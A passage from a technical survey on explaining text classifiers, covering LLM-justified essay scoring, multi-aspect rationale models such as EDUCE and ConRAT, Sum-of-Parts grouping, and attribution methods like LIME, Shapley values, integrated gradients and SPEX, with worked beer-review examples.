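Do, Ryu and Lee (2025), in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, gave a large language model human scores and asked it to justify them. They then trained a smaller model to produce both scores and justifications, one trait at a time. Average agreement was 0.664 without training on justifications, 0.682 when the model gave the justification first, and 0.711 when it gave the score first. Training on justifications therefore helped, but in the more accurate version the written justification cannot have influenced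 the score, because the model had already given the score.

This system treats the overall score as another trait. In one example, an essay about patience received 2 for content, 2 for organization, 3 for style and 4 for conventions, each out of 6, and 11 out of 30 overall. The large model's justification for the 11 mentions weaknesses in organization, content and style but gives no rule for combining the trait scores. A plain sum cannot be the rule for the whole scale, even though it gives 11 here, because it could never exceed 24. *Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) likewise describes the overall score as "how well all traits combine" without specifying how.

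Other systems write the explanations before the scores. In *Rationale Behind Essay Scores* (2024), a large language model writes a rationale for each trait, and a smaller model predicts the scores from the essay and these rationales. Adding the rationales raised average agreement from 0.695 to 0.708. The rationales can influence the scores, but the smaller model can also use evidence in the essay that no rationale mentions.

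Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring*, come closer to connecting the traits with the overall score. Their model, HiFTS, writes feedback on the whole essay, then on broad dimensions and individual traits, before giving the trait scores and the overall score. The overall score can therefore draw on everything the model has already written.

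But HiFTS also receives an estimate of the overall score from a separate BERT model before it starts writing. Without this estimate, agreement on the overall score of Chinese school essays fell from 0.656 to 0.579, while average agreement on the traits fell only from 0.439 to 0.420. With the same fixed estimate for every essay, overall agreement fell to 0.411. The estimate may also influence the feedback, but its much larger effect on the overall score than on the trait scores suggests that the trait feedback does not fully explain the overall score. The evidence is limited to one training run and about 95 test essays.

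### The cost of aspect labels

All the multi-aspect models need labels for the aspects. MARE trains on one aspect at a time, so each review needs a label for only one aspect. This also used 18 percent less memory and 25 percent less time than training on all the aspects at once, and produced slightly better rationales. But someone still has to choose the aspects and label enough examples of each.

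Aspect labels can be expensive and unreliable. For their Chinese dataset, Yang and colleagues had two trained experts score 951 essays on 34 traits. The experts' agreement averaged 0.41 on the traits and 0.57 on the overall score. An explanation of a trait score may therefore explain a number that experts often disagree on.

Many datasets have only an overall label, a setting that Antognini calls "more challenging and realistic".

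## Can a model find the aspects from the overall label alone?

When a model is trained only on overall verdicts, its training data doesn't list the aspects or mark which phrases concern each one. The model can only look for concepts, which here means kinds of excerpt that recur across many reviews and together predict the verdict. Researchers hope people will recognise these concepts as aspects such as taste and smell.

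### EDUCE

Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019), in *EDUCE*, describe an early model of this kind for text. The researcher sets the number of concepts, typically ten, and the model handles each text in three steps:

1. For each concept, a neural network that reads the whole text selects one excerpt of 3 to 10 words.
2. A small classifier decides from that excerpt alone whether the concept is present, and records a 1 or a 0.
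3. For each class, a linear classifier adds up the weights of the concepts that are present. The class with the highest total wins.

The last step receives only ten ones and zeros, so anyone with the weights can recompute the decision by hand. Four ideal concepts, one for each phrase in the artificial beer classifier, could have the weights 1, 1, 2 and −1. The linear classifier has no constant term, so it would also need a concept present in every review, with a weight of −1.5, to reproduce the threshold of 2.

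Training on the overall label alone does not require each concept to be coherent. Bouchacourt and Denoyer therefore add another classifier, which takes the excerpts marked as present and predicts which concept each one came from. This requires no annotation, because the model selects each excerpt for a particular concept, and that concept serves as the correct answer. Training lowers this classifier's loss along with the prediction loss, so excerpts for the same concept become similar to each other and different from those for other concepts.

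On DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, a new classifier could identify the concept behind 82.4 percent of the excerpts. Without the extra loss, the figure was 25.9 percent. EDUCE's simple last step makes it somewhat less accurate than a network that reads the full text. It scores 97.0 percent compared with 98.75 on DBpedia, and 87.5 compared with 92.1 on news topics.

But excerpts that a classifier can tell apart don't necessarily share a theme. One of the DBpedia concepts includes "is a top 50 company", "is a genus of crane fly" and "was a type viia u-boat", which have little in common except their grammar. A decision based on this concept is hard to understand, even though it is easy to recompute.

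EDUCE's concepts for beer reviews make more sense. For one concept, 97 percent of the selected words were about appearance. For another, 92 percent were about smell, and for a third, 78 percent were about palate. No concept was mainly about taste, and one collected remarks such as "12 ounce bottle acquired in a trade". However, Bouchacourt and Denoyer trained this version on all five ratings at once, which gave the model plenty of information about the separate aspects, so the experiment doesn't show whether the overall label would have been enough.

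### How ConRAT works

ConRAT, the model that Antognini and Faltings proposed along with their objection to single selections, does learn from the overall label alone. Like EDUCE, it selects one excerpt for each of *K* concepts, but its predictor reads the words:

1. A recurrent network reads the whole text and scores every possible starting position for each concept. It samples one start per concept, using the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, and selects the next ℓ words. This gives *K* masks, each a single block of fixed length.
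2. A selector turns each excerpt into a vector *H*ₖ and uses it to estimate whether the review really discusses that concept. It then sets a switch *s*ₖ to 1 or 0.
3. A predictor reads each excerpt separately and gives it a score for every class, *P*ₖ.
4. The model adds up the scores and converts the totals into probabilities:

class probabilities = softmax(Σ αₖ *P*ₖ *s*ₖ)

Here αₖ is a number the model learns for each concept, and the softmax function ensures that the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. With *K* = 1, ConRAT is an ordinary rationale model.

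Antognini and Faltings used a fixed length because their first attempt, masks of flexible length with continuity penalties, gave much worse results. They suspect that a single label was too weak a signal for so many constraints.

For the copper-coloured beer, an ideal ConRAT would select all four phrases. Their contributions αₖ*P*ₖ, measured as "positive" minus "negative", would be +1, +1, +2 and −1. The reader would see the complaint, its direction, the extra weight of the taste, and the fact that the model adds these numbers. Unlike a plain highlight, an explanation in this form can therefore meet every requirement for completeness except naming the aspects.

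Nothing in the label stops all *K* excerpts from landing on "tastes superb", so ConRAT has two penalties:

- overlap = ‖*MM*ᵀ − ℓ*I*‖²
- diversity = average cosine similarity between *H*ⱼ and *H*ₖ, over all pairs of different concepts

*M* contains the masks as rows and *I* is the identity matrix. Each off-diagonal entry of *MM*ᵀ counts the words that two excerpts share, and the overlap penalty sums the squares of these counts. Two excerpts that share 5 words add 25 twice, since the matrix contains each pair in both orders. The diversity penalty compares content, so it also discourages selecting two separate remarks about taste. Neither penalty depends on the switches, because otherwise the model could avoid both penalties by switching off all excerpts except one.

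ConRAT has two further, optional techniques. In the first, it learns from a teacher, an ordinary network that reads full texts, and is penalized for the squared difference between their predictions. The second is pruning. After training, the researcher keeps only the concepts whose excerpts overlap least with the others on the validation data. The published rule overrides the selector by setting the switch to 1 for every concept kept and to 0 for the rest. A pruned model that keeps the smell concept therefore shows an excerpt for it even when a review never mentions smell.

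### The beer test

Antognini and Faltings sampled 60,000 beer reviews, half positive and half negative, without de-correlating the ratings. They trained ConRAT with ten concepts, pruned them to five, and matched those by hand to the annotated aspects: appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression. The competing extractors trained separately on the rating for each aspect and selected one block of the same length. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the five aspects. Invariant rationalization was the best competitor at every length.

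| Words per excerpt | 2016 model | Invariant rationalization | ConRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.4 | 18.1 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 23.2 | 25.5 | 28.0 |
| 20 | 24.9 | 34.8 | 44.9 |

With 20 words highlighted, ConRAT beat every competitor on every aspect, even though it was trained without ratings for appearance, aroma, palate or taste. Antognini and Faltings suggest that correlations between the ratings caused more errors in the competitors than in ConRAT.

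But ConRAT's advantage depends on long excerpts. With 10-word excerpts, invariant rationalization did better than ConRAT on appearance, and the 2016 model did better on aroma and palate. With 5-word excerpts, ConRAT fell slightly behind on average. It did best with five 20-word excerpts, which together make up more than half of the average review in this sample (184 words).

ConRAT's biggest lead was on overall impression, with an F1 of 60.7 compared with 39.2 for invariant rationalization. Sentences about overall impression, such as "this is an absolutely fantastic beer", state the reviewer's verdict. They predict the overall label very well but give no reason for it. Without overall impression, the average F1 at 20 words is 40.9 for ConRAT and 33.8 for invariant rationalization, so the lead shrinks from 10 points to 7.

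Matching each concept by hand to the closest aspect also helped, since it can only raise the score. The competing methods had no such choice because their training label fixed the aspect. Hand matching also means a person supplied the aspect names, which a complete explanation needs.

Beer reviews may also be unusually easy to divide. In four of the five reviews that Antognini and Faltings print in full, the reviewer marks the sections with headings or initials, such as "a" for appearance and "s" for smell. This layout greatly helps a model that has to select separate, dissimilar blocks. The model might do worse on an ordinary paragraph that moves back and forth between aspects.

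ConRAT predicted 91.4 percent of the overall labels correctly at 20 words, the same as its full-text teacher, while invariant rationalization reached 82.9 percent. Part of this gap must come from the amount of text, since ConRAT's predictor received five blocks and invariant rationalization's received only one.

Antognini and Faltings also tested whether ConRAT could predict if each of the four unrated aspects was good or bad. With 10-word excerpts, it was right 84 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the aspect. With 20-word excerpts, it was right 68 to 81 percent of the time, compared with 85 to 96 percent for invariant rationalization. The 20-word version agreed best with the annotations but was the worst at predicting whether each aspect was good or bad, so a reader who relied on its scores to see what the reviewer liked would often be misled.

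### Where the aspects come from

Antognini and Faltings tested what each part of ConRAT contributes by removing the parts one at a time from a version with five concepts and 10-word excerpts.

| Version | Label accuracy (%) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 89.64 | 26.90 |
| No overlap penalty | 91.05 | 18.37 |
| No diversity penalty | 90.85 | 16.95 |
| All switches set to 1 | 89.74 | 21.42 |
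| No teacher | 86.52 | 26.99 |

Without either penalty, the model predicted the label slightly better but found the aspects much less well. Antognini and Faltings attribute the higher accuracy to spurious correlations. Alternatively, several excerpts of the strongest evidence may predict the label better than one excerpt per aspect. In either case, the overall label alone was not enough for the model to find the aspects. It relied largely on the penalties, which forced the excerpts apart.

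The teacher, by contrast, raised accuracy by three points but left the F1 score almost unchanged, so a model can get better at predicting verdicts without getting better at separating aspects.

The average F1 also depends on the number of concepts, *K*. With 20-word excerpts, and always pruning to five concepts, it was 41.4 for *K* = 5, 44.9 for *K* = 10 and 32.8 for *K* = 20. Twenty excerpts of 20 words would total 400 words, more than twice the length of the average review, so many have to overlap. Antognini and Faltings suspect that the excerpts about real aspects are among those that overlap, in which case pruning discards them and keeps less relevant ones.

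Label accuracy barely reflected this drop, at 91.0, 91.4 and 90.2 percent. Someone with only overall labels could not tell from accuracy that 20 concepts was a poor choice. They would have to read the excerpts, or already know roughly how many aspects to expect.

### Evidence against the verdict

The other test used 24,000 Amazon electronics reviews whose writers had listed pros and cons. Antognini and Faltings treated the first 50 words after "pros:" and after "cons:" as the correct evidence for each side. They set the excerpt length to 30 words and did not use a teacher.

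With a single excerpt, ConRAT had an F1 of 41.3 for finding evidence that supported the label, compared with 36.0 for the best competitor and 23.8 for the 2016 model. To find evidence both for and against the label, versions of ConRAT were trained with up to six concepts and then pruned to the two most dissimilar.

| Model | Supporting evidence (F1) | Opposing evidence (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Class-wise rationales | 24.2 | 32.2 |
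| ConRAT, 2 concepts | 24.6 | 6.5 |
| ConRAT, 4 concepts | 33.9 | 21.6 |
| ConRAT, 6 concepts | 36.6 | 23.6 |

The class-wise method, which trains one extractor for each side, was clearly better at finding the opposing evidence. ConRAT's formula can represent "thin and watery in the mouth" as a negative, but like other extractors, ConRAT is trained to predict the label, which does little to encourage selecting a complaint in a positive review.

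### The crowd-worker test

Antognini and Faltings also showed Mechanical Turk workers single excerpts from the beer reviews, with the rest of the text hidden. The workers had to guess both the aspect and whether the opinion was favourable, so random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. Each combination of aspect, model and excerpt length had 100 reviews. The workers did best with ConRAT's excerpts, followed by those from invariant rationalization. For every model, they made the most mistakes on aroma and palate, which Antognini and Faltings think people confuse with taste.

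This suggests that people can understand ConRAT's excerpts without their context. But the test, like the F1 scores, measures the excerpts' plausibility, not how the predictor used them.

### Whether the weights explain the verdict

ConRAT is more transparent than a model that only highlights text, because its excerpts' contributions add up exactly to the score for each class. The αₖ are harder to interpret, because each contribution is the product αₖ*P*ₖ, although Antognini and Faltings describe αₖ alone as the degree to which each concept contributes to the prediction. An excerpt with α = 0.5 and a score of 4 counts as much as one with α = 2 and a score of 1, so a reader who compared only the αₖ could rank the excerpts wrongly.

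The αₖ are also the same for every text. Suppose a reviewer writes that taste hardly matters in a cheap beer for a hot day. The predictor scores taste from the taste excerpt alone, so this remark can affect the taste score only if the excerpt includes it.

For the same reason, excerpts cannot interact. Consider a classifier that calls a beer positive if the review praises both colour and taste, or both smell and palate. Here are four reviews:

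| Praised aspects | Label |
|---|---|
| colour and taste | positive |
| smell and palate | positive |
| colour and smell | negative |
| taste and palate | negative |

The two positive reviews together contain the same four compliments as the two negative ones. If each compliment adds the same amount to the score wherever it appears, both pairs have the same combined score, so no choice of weights can put both positive reviews above the threshold and both negative ones below it.

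A trained ConRAT might get around the restriction in a way that makes its explanation worse. The network that selects the excerpts reads the whole review, so it could select a weaker remark about taste whenever the review criticises the colour. The predictions would then reflect the interaction, but the reader would see only the remark about taste. Antognini and Faltings did not test for such leaks. They also did not check the weights, for example by training ConRAT on labels from a known rule and comparing its contributions with the true ones.

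### Groups of words that count together

Interactions are the main concern of You, Qu and colleagues (2025), who in *Sum-of-Parts* study models that add up contributions from groups of features. They measure how well such a sum describes a function *f* by deleting everything except a subset *S* of the input:

insertion error = |*f*(*S*) − *f*(empty input) − total contribution of all groups that lie entirely within *S*|

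Adding this up over all possible subsets gives the total error.

A small case shows why single words can be the wrong unit. Suppose that praise of the colour and praise of the smell each add a point, but only if the review also praises the taste:

score = AT + RT

With all three compliments, the score is 2. If each compliment must have one fixed contribution, the smallest possible total error over the eight subsets is 2. Giving taste a contribution of 1 and the others 0 achieves this minimum. It overstates the score of taste alone by 1 and understates the score of the full review by 1. It also makes the colour and the smell seem irrelevant, although removing either compliment from the full review would lower the score by 1.

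Two groups, {colour, taste} and {smell, taste}, remove the error completely. Each contributes 1, and the sum is right for every subset.

You et al. prove a lower bound for a general version of this case. They divide the features into three equal parts and add two products, one of all the features in the first two parts and one of all the features in the last two. Finding the best contributions for single features is a linear programming problem, and its dual gives a lower bound on the total error. They calculate this bound for up to 20 features and find that it grows roughly exponentially. They conjecture that it keeps growing this way, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

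They also prove that if the function is a polynomial with *m* terms, at most *m* groups are needed to make the total error zero. The same groups also make a similar, deletion-based error zero. In the proof, each term's group consists of the features that the term multiplies. The term keeps its value and the group counts if all of these features remain, but deleting any of them sets that feature to zero, so the term becomes zero and the group no longer counts.

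The theorem guarantees that suitable groups exist, but they may not be easy to understand. The score of the artificial beer classifier, A + R + 2T − P, has four terms with one phrase each, so four separate phrases describe it perfectly. Its label is more complicated. As a polynomial that equals 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the label is

T + AR − ART − PT − APR + APT + PRT

A sum of groups matches the label on every subset only if it includes all seven terms. The group with all three compliments contributes −1, but only to correct for counting two sufficient reasons at once, not because the compliments count against the beer. The four contributions to the score, together with the threshold, are a much better explanation for a reader.

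### The Sum-of-Parts method

The method that You and colleagues propose turns an existing classifier into a sum of groups:

1. An attention module creates up to 20 groups, each containing the 20 percent of the features with the highest attention scores. Groups can overlap.
2. The original classifier, whose parameters stay fixed, makes a separate prediction *y*ᵢ from each group.
3. A second attention module gives each group a weight *c*ᵢ. The weights are never negative, and many are exactly 0, so the reader has fewer groups to look at.
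4. The output is Σ *c*ᵢ*y*ᵢ.

Training uses only the final labels. Unlike ConRAT's αₖ, the weights can change from one text to the next. A group can also combine words from different parts of a text, so it could contain both the colour and the taste. But the groups are not concepts, because each comes from the attention of one position in the input, and the third group in one review need not share a theme with the third group in another. A person would have to work out what each group is about for every review.

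The sum is exact, but it doesn't explain how the classifier gets from a group to *y*ᵢ. Information could also leak through the choice of groups, as with other extractors. You et al. tested this on images by training separate classifiers to predict the label from the shapes of the groups alone. A convolutional network was right 0.10 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A simpler linear classifier reached 2.62 percent, so the shapes contain a little information about the label. They did not report this test for text.

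Their only text experiment uses MultiRC, in which a model reads a passage, a question and a possible answer, then decides whether the answer is correct.

| Method | Share of wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| BERT, reading everything | 0.318 ± 0.021 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.366 ± 0.021 |
| Single selection with RISE scores | 0.366 ± 0.025 |
| Single selection with FRESH | 0.386 ± 0.039 |

The difference between Sum-of-Parts and FRESH, which makes one selection from attention scores, is within the stated uncertainty. A single selection based on RISE, which scores words by randomly hiding parts of the input, did just as well as Sum-of-Parts. Sum-of-Parts and FRESH also had the same overlap, 0.176, with the evidence that people had marked. So this experiment provides no real evidence that several groups are better than one for text.

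MultiRC is also a poor test of that question. Checking an answer against a passage may require several sentences, but it doesn't involve weighing aspects against each other, such as a good taste against a thin palate. For MultiRC, You and colleagues also used only one attention head. They note that groups from the same head tend to be similar, so twenty groups may offer little more than one.

On MultiRC, Sum-of-Parts scored worst of all the methods in a deletion test, which removes the most important words and rewards a sharp fall in the predicted probability. The Sum-of-Parts paper argues that this test penalises models that use several sources of evidence, since one group of words can make up for the loss of another. That objection is reasonable, because an explanation can accurately identify the reasons for a prediction even if the probability stays high when one of them is removed.

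The clear gains are on images. On ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with outlined objects, Sum-of-Parts had an error rate of 26.7 percent, compared with 30.6 percent for the best single selection. The original classifier, given the whole image, had an error rate of 9.7 percent. The overlap between Sum-of-Parts' groups and the outlined objects was 0.630, compared with 0.511 for the next best method. Adding groups reduced the error up to about five groups, and the error was 6 percentage points higher with two groups than with five.

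## Do attribution scores give a fuller account?

ConRAT can show how its evidence adds up because Antognini and Faltings built the sum into the model. Attribution methods produce a similar sum for an existing classifier. Their scores are signed numbers, so unlike a mask, they can show which evidence counts against the prediction and how much each piece of evidence counts.

### Three ways to calculate the scores

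LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, imitates a classifier's behaviour around one text:

1. It deletes random selections of words and records the classifier's output for each shortened version.
2. It gives more weight to versions that are closer to the original.
3. It fits a linear model that predicts the output from the words that remain, using at most *K* words.

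The fitted coefficients are the scores. When a model predicts flu, for example, LIME might list "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues also used LIME on a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. The scores showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

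Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a text of *n* words, let *v*(*S*) be the classifier's output when only the words in the set *S* remain. The Shapley value of word *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. This is the average change in the output when word *i* arrives, if the words return to an empty text one at a time in random order. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ sets, so for long texts programs estimate the values from a sample. The best-known estimates, SHAP, come from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

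Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, uses the slope of the output instead of deletions. It compares the input *x* with a baseline *x*′, an input that is supposed to contain no information:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

The program moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, usually in 20 to 300 steps, and averages the slope along the way. The slope at the input alone would be misleading, because a network's output often levels off once the input contains enough evidence, and the slope is then 0 even for the words that produced the output. A word's score is the sum over the entries of its vector.

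Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy

sum of the scores = output for the input − output for the baseline

Researchers call this property efficiency for Shapley values and completeness for integrated gradients. LIME does not guarantee it. The property is useful because it means the scores account for the whole difference in the output, but it is much weaker than the four requirements for a complete explanation. It concerns only the total, and scores can have the right total without showing the aspects or the rule.

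### The scores for the beer review

For the copper-coloured beer, take as the baseline a review with all four phrases deleted. Its score is 0 and its label is negative. The Shapley values depend on whether they explain the score or the label:

| Phrase | Score (A + R + 2T − P) | Label (1 = positive, 0 = negative) |
|---|---|---|
| "tastes superb" | 2 | 5/6 |
| "a lovely copper colour" | 1 | 1/6 |
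| "a fresh, citrusy smell" | 1 | 1/6 |
| "thin and watery in the mouth" | −1 | −1/6 |
| Total | 3 | 1 |

Each phrase changes the score by the same amount regardless of when it is added, so the Shapley values for the score are the classifier's weights. A phrase's effect on the label depends on the order, and the four phrases can be added in 24 orders. The praise of taste turns the label positive in 20 of them, the phrases about colour and smell do so in 4 each, and the complaint turns it back to negative in 4.

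Both columns improve on a highlight. They give the complaint a negative score and show that taste counted most. They also distinguish the classifier from one that ignores the palate and uses the rule A + R + 2T ≥ 3, which Darwiche and Hirth's complete reason could not do. Under that rule, the Shapley values for the label are 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0.

But the columns differ on how much more taste counted than colour: twice as much for the score and five times as much for the label. A linear fit to the label, with all 16 possible selections of phrases counting equally, gives three times as much. All three ratios are correct, but only the first is the ratio of the weights in the classifier's rule. The other two reflect how often each phrase is decisive. Integrated gradients cannot explain the label, because a yes-or-no output has no usable slope. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend arithmetic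 completeness especially where people use the score as a number, as when a model sets insurance premiums.

### The right total with the wrong rule

The label's Shapley values add up to 1, but they can still mislead a reader about parts of the review. The colour and smell phrases have a combined value of only 1/3 but are enough on their own for a positive label, while the taste and complaint phrases have a combined value of 2/3 but on their own give a negative one. No other set of numbers would fix this, because even the best linear fit explains only 75 percent of the variation in the label across the 16 selections.

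Every compliment has a Shapley value of 1/3 for the label under each of the rules A + R + T ≥ 1, A + R + T ≥ 2 and A + R + T ≥ 3. The scores therefore cannot show which of these rules the classifier uses, and neither can a highlight of every relevant phrase.

The same gap appears with two features and no threshold. Suppose *x*₁ stands for praise of the colour and *x*₂ for praise of the taste, and the review contains both:

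| | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2*x*₁*x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the review | 2 | 2 |
| Scores of *x*₁ and *x*₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Output without *x*₂ | 1 | 0 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same scores in both columns, even though praise of the colour adds a point by itself in the first and adds nothing in the second unless the reviewer also praises the taste. A linear fit that weights all four combinations equally also gives coefficients of 1 and 1, but it matches the first function perfectly and explains only two thirds of the variation in the second. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a highly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation, and suggest reporting how well the fit matches the classifier. From that figure, a reader could tell that the fit misses an interaction, but not which one.

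The scores fully account for the weights and the rule only if the reader also knows that the classifier adds up its evidence and where its threshold lies. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between input features or the logic of the network.

Attribution methods may disagree when a classifier does not add up its evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example min(*x*₁, *x*₂), which could describe a reviewer who rates a beer by its worst aspect. With *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients assign all the credit to *x*₁, because it is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

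### The choice of baseline

An attribution score measures a difference, so it depends on what the review is compared with. Suppose each of the four phrases appears in half of all reviews, and the baseline is the average review instead of an empty one. The values for the beer score become 1 for taste, 1/2 each for colour and smell, and −1/2 for the palate. They add up to 1.5, because the average score is 1.5. If the review is compared only with reviews of a brand whose colour every reviewer praises, colour gets 0. That value makes sense as a measure of what sets this review apart, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the classifier ignores colour.

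No method can avoid this choice by dividing the output itself among the features. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a model that always outputs the same non-zero number. None of its features matters, so each should score 0, but zeros can't add up to that number.

It is not obvious how to represent an absence of information in text. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros for every word, although no real text produces one. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists three alternatives: the vector for a masked word, the vector for padding, and the average of all word vectors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the mask is a meaningful baseline for a model that has learned to fill in masked words, because it has seen masks throughout its training.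 Models that only predict the next word have no mask symbol.

Shapley values have the same problem whenever a word is absent. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes three common ways to replace it: with random values, with values likely given the remaining words, or with values that follow the causal structure of the data. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show that such choices lead to very different results, and that some methods give credit to features the model never uses.

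When aspects are correlated, their scores can depend on how the program handles absent phrases. Suppose a classifier uses only praise of taste, and half of all reviewers praise both taste and colour while the others praise neither. If the program deletes absent phrases, then in a review that praises both, taste gets 1 and colour gets 0. If it fills them in with likely values, taste and colour each get 1/4, because praise of colour implies praise of taste.

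The need to choose what the model outputs when words are missing weakens a common argument for Shapley values, that they are the only fair way to divide the credit. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* proves that only one additive explanation satisfies three properties, including that a word's score must not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context. But the theorem assumes that this choice has already been made, and Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the many options make the uniqueness result meaningless. Similarly, other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) had to use different sets of axioms to establish uniqueness in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

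### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A person who disputes a verdict may want to know what would have changed it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, ask whether attribution scores can answer such questions. They prove that, under three conditions, a user who relies on the scores cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing:

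- The method is complete in the arithmetic sense and linear. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.
- The feature varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values, and the baseline includes values outside the small range that the user is asking about.
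- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Even with a single feature, an attribution may not show whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the model's score. Suppose a model's score for a beer rises from 0 to 3 as its sweetness goes from 0 to 6, then falls to 2 at a sweetness of 8 and keeps falling. For a beer with a sweetness of 8 and a baseline of 0, completeness requires an attribution of +2, although making the beer sweeter would lower its score. A model whose score rises steadily from 0 to 2 over the same range gets the same attribution. Bilodeau et al. prove more generally that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, a rich enough class of models contains one with both. The lower bound for single features in You et al. concerns much simpler functions and a different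 kind of error.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the scores are correct if the model is linear. But Bilodeau and colleagues also show that failures need not be rare. For functions of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a bell curve, the attribution at *x* = 1 has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time with suitable baselines.

They then trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution scores could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

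None of the datasets was text. The theorem also does not directly apply to word deletion, because a word that is either present or absent has only two values, too few for the second condition. The conditions can hold for integrated gradients on word vectors, but most readers want to know what would happen if the reviewer had not written "superb", not what a slight shift in its vector would do. The functions *x*₁ + *x*₂ and 2*x*₁*x*₂ already show that the scores are not enough to answer that question.

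Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. This can take many runs. In their example, detecting whether a model responds to small changes in ten features takes about 20,000 runs for a success rate above 90 percent. Questions about single deletions take far fewer. Deleting each phrase of the beer review in turn takes four runs and shows that the label flips only when the phrase about taste is deleted.

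A method can also fall outside the theorem by giving up the first condition, but this has a drawback. The scores in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) are neither complete nor linear. Only their relative values matter, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing, and their total has no meaning. Falling outside the theorem also doesn't prove that a method answers such questions correctly.

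### Scores for combinations of words

The obvious remedy for missing interactions is to score combinations as well as single words. For two features, the interaction is

*v*(both) − *v*(only the first) − *v*(only the second) + *v*(neither)

This score is 0 for *x*₁ + *x*₂ and 2 for 2*x*₁*x*₂, so it separates the two functions, which single scores could not do. *Faith-Shap* (2022) extends Shapley values to groups up to a chosen size while keeping the total correct. Scoring every group soon becomes impractical, because an average beer review of 145 words has 10,440 pairs and 497,640 triples.

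*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) made such scores possible for about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few interactions matter. In one of its examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX finds that the two words count as a pair.

SPEX writes the classifier's output as a sum of patterns, a Fourier transform for features that are either present or absent:

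*f*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^|*S* ∩ *T*| *F*(*T*)

Here *S* contains the words that remain, the sum runs over all sets of words *T*, and *F*(*T*) measures the importance of the set *T*. In this notation, a feature that raises the output has a negative coefficient. Each single feature has a coefficient of −1/2 in both *x*₁ + *x*₂ and 2*x*₁*x*₂, but the coefficient of the pair is 0 in *x*₁ + *x*₂ and 1/2 in 2*x*₁*x*₂.

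Finding the few large coefficients among 2ⁿ is hard, so SPEX chooses masks that sort the coefficients into groups, most of which contain at most one large coefficient. It then shifts the masks according to an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over a noisy line. Each shift either flips the sign of the large coefficient or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words are in that coefficient's set, so the sequence of signs identifies the set. SPEX decodes the isolated coefficients, uses them to separate those in the remaining groups, and repeats.

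Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, measuring how well each explanation predicted the model's output after random masking. For long inputs, SPEX did up to 20 percent better than methods that score words individually. In one question with 128 sentences of background, the group of three sentences that SPEX ranked most important matched the three that annotators had marked as necessary.

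SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this by a factor of ten using another regularity. When a large group of features interacts, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. Among the strongest interactions in film reviews and image captions, more than 80 percent of the sets left by dropping one feature were also among the strongest. Gradient-boosted trees, which are sums of small decision trees, learn this kind of structure easily. ProxySPEX therefore:

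1. masks random sets of words and records the model's outputs;
2. trains the trees to predict those outputs;
3. reads the interactions from the trees and keeps the largest.

On film reviews of 256 to 512 words and three other datasets, its explanations predicted the masked outputs roughly 15 to 25 percent better than single-word scores from LASSO, a regression method that sets most scores to 0. The tests used between 4,096 and 16,384 runs for a review of 256 words. Butler and colleagues chose LASSO for the comparison because SHAP had done worse than predicting the average output. Shapley values divide the credit for one output and are not meant to predict thousands of others, so this test is harsh on them, but it is relevant to readers who use them to guess what a deletion would do.

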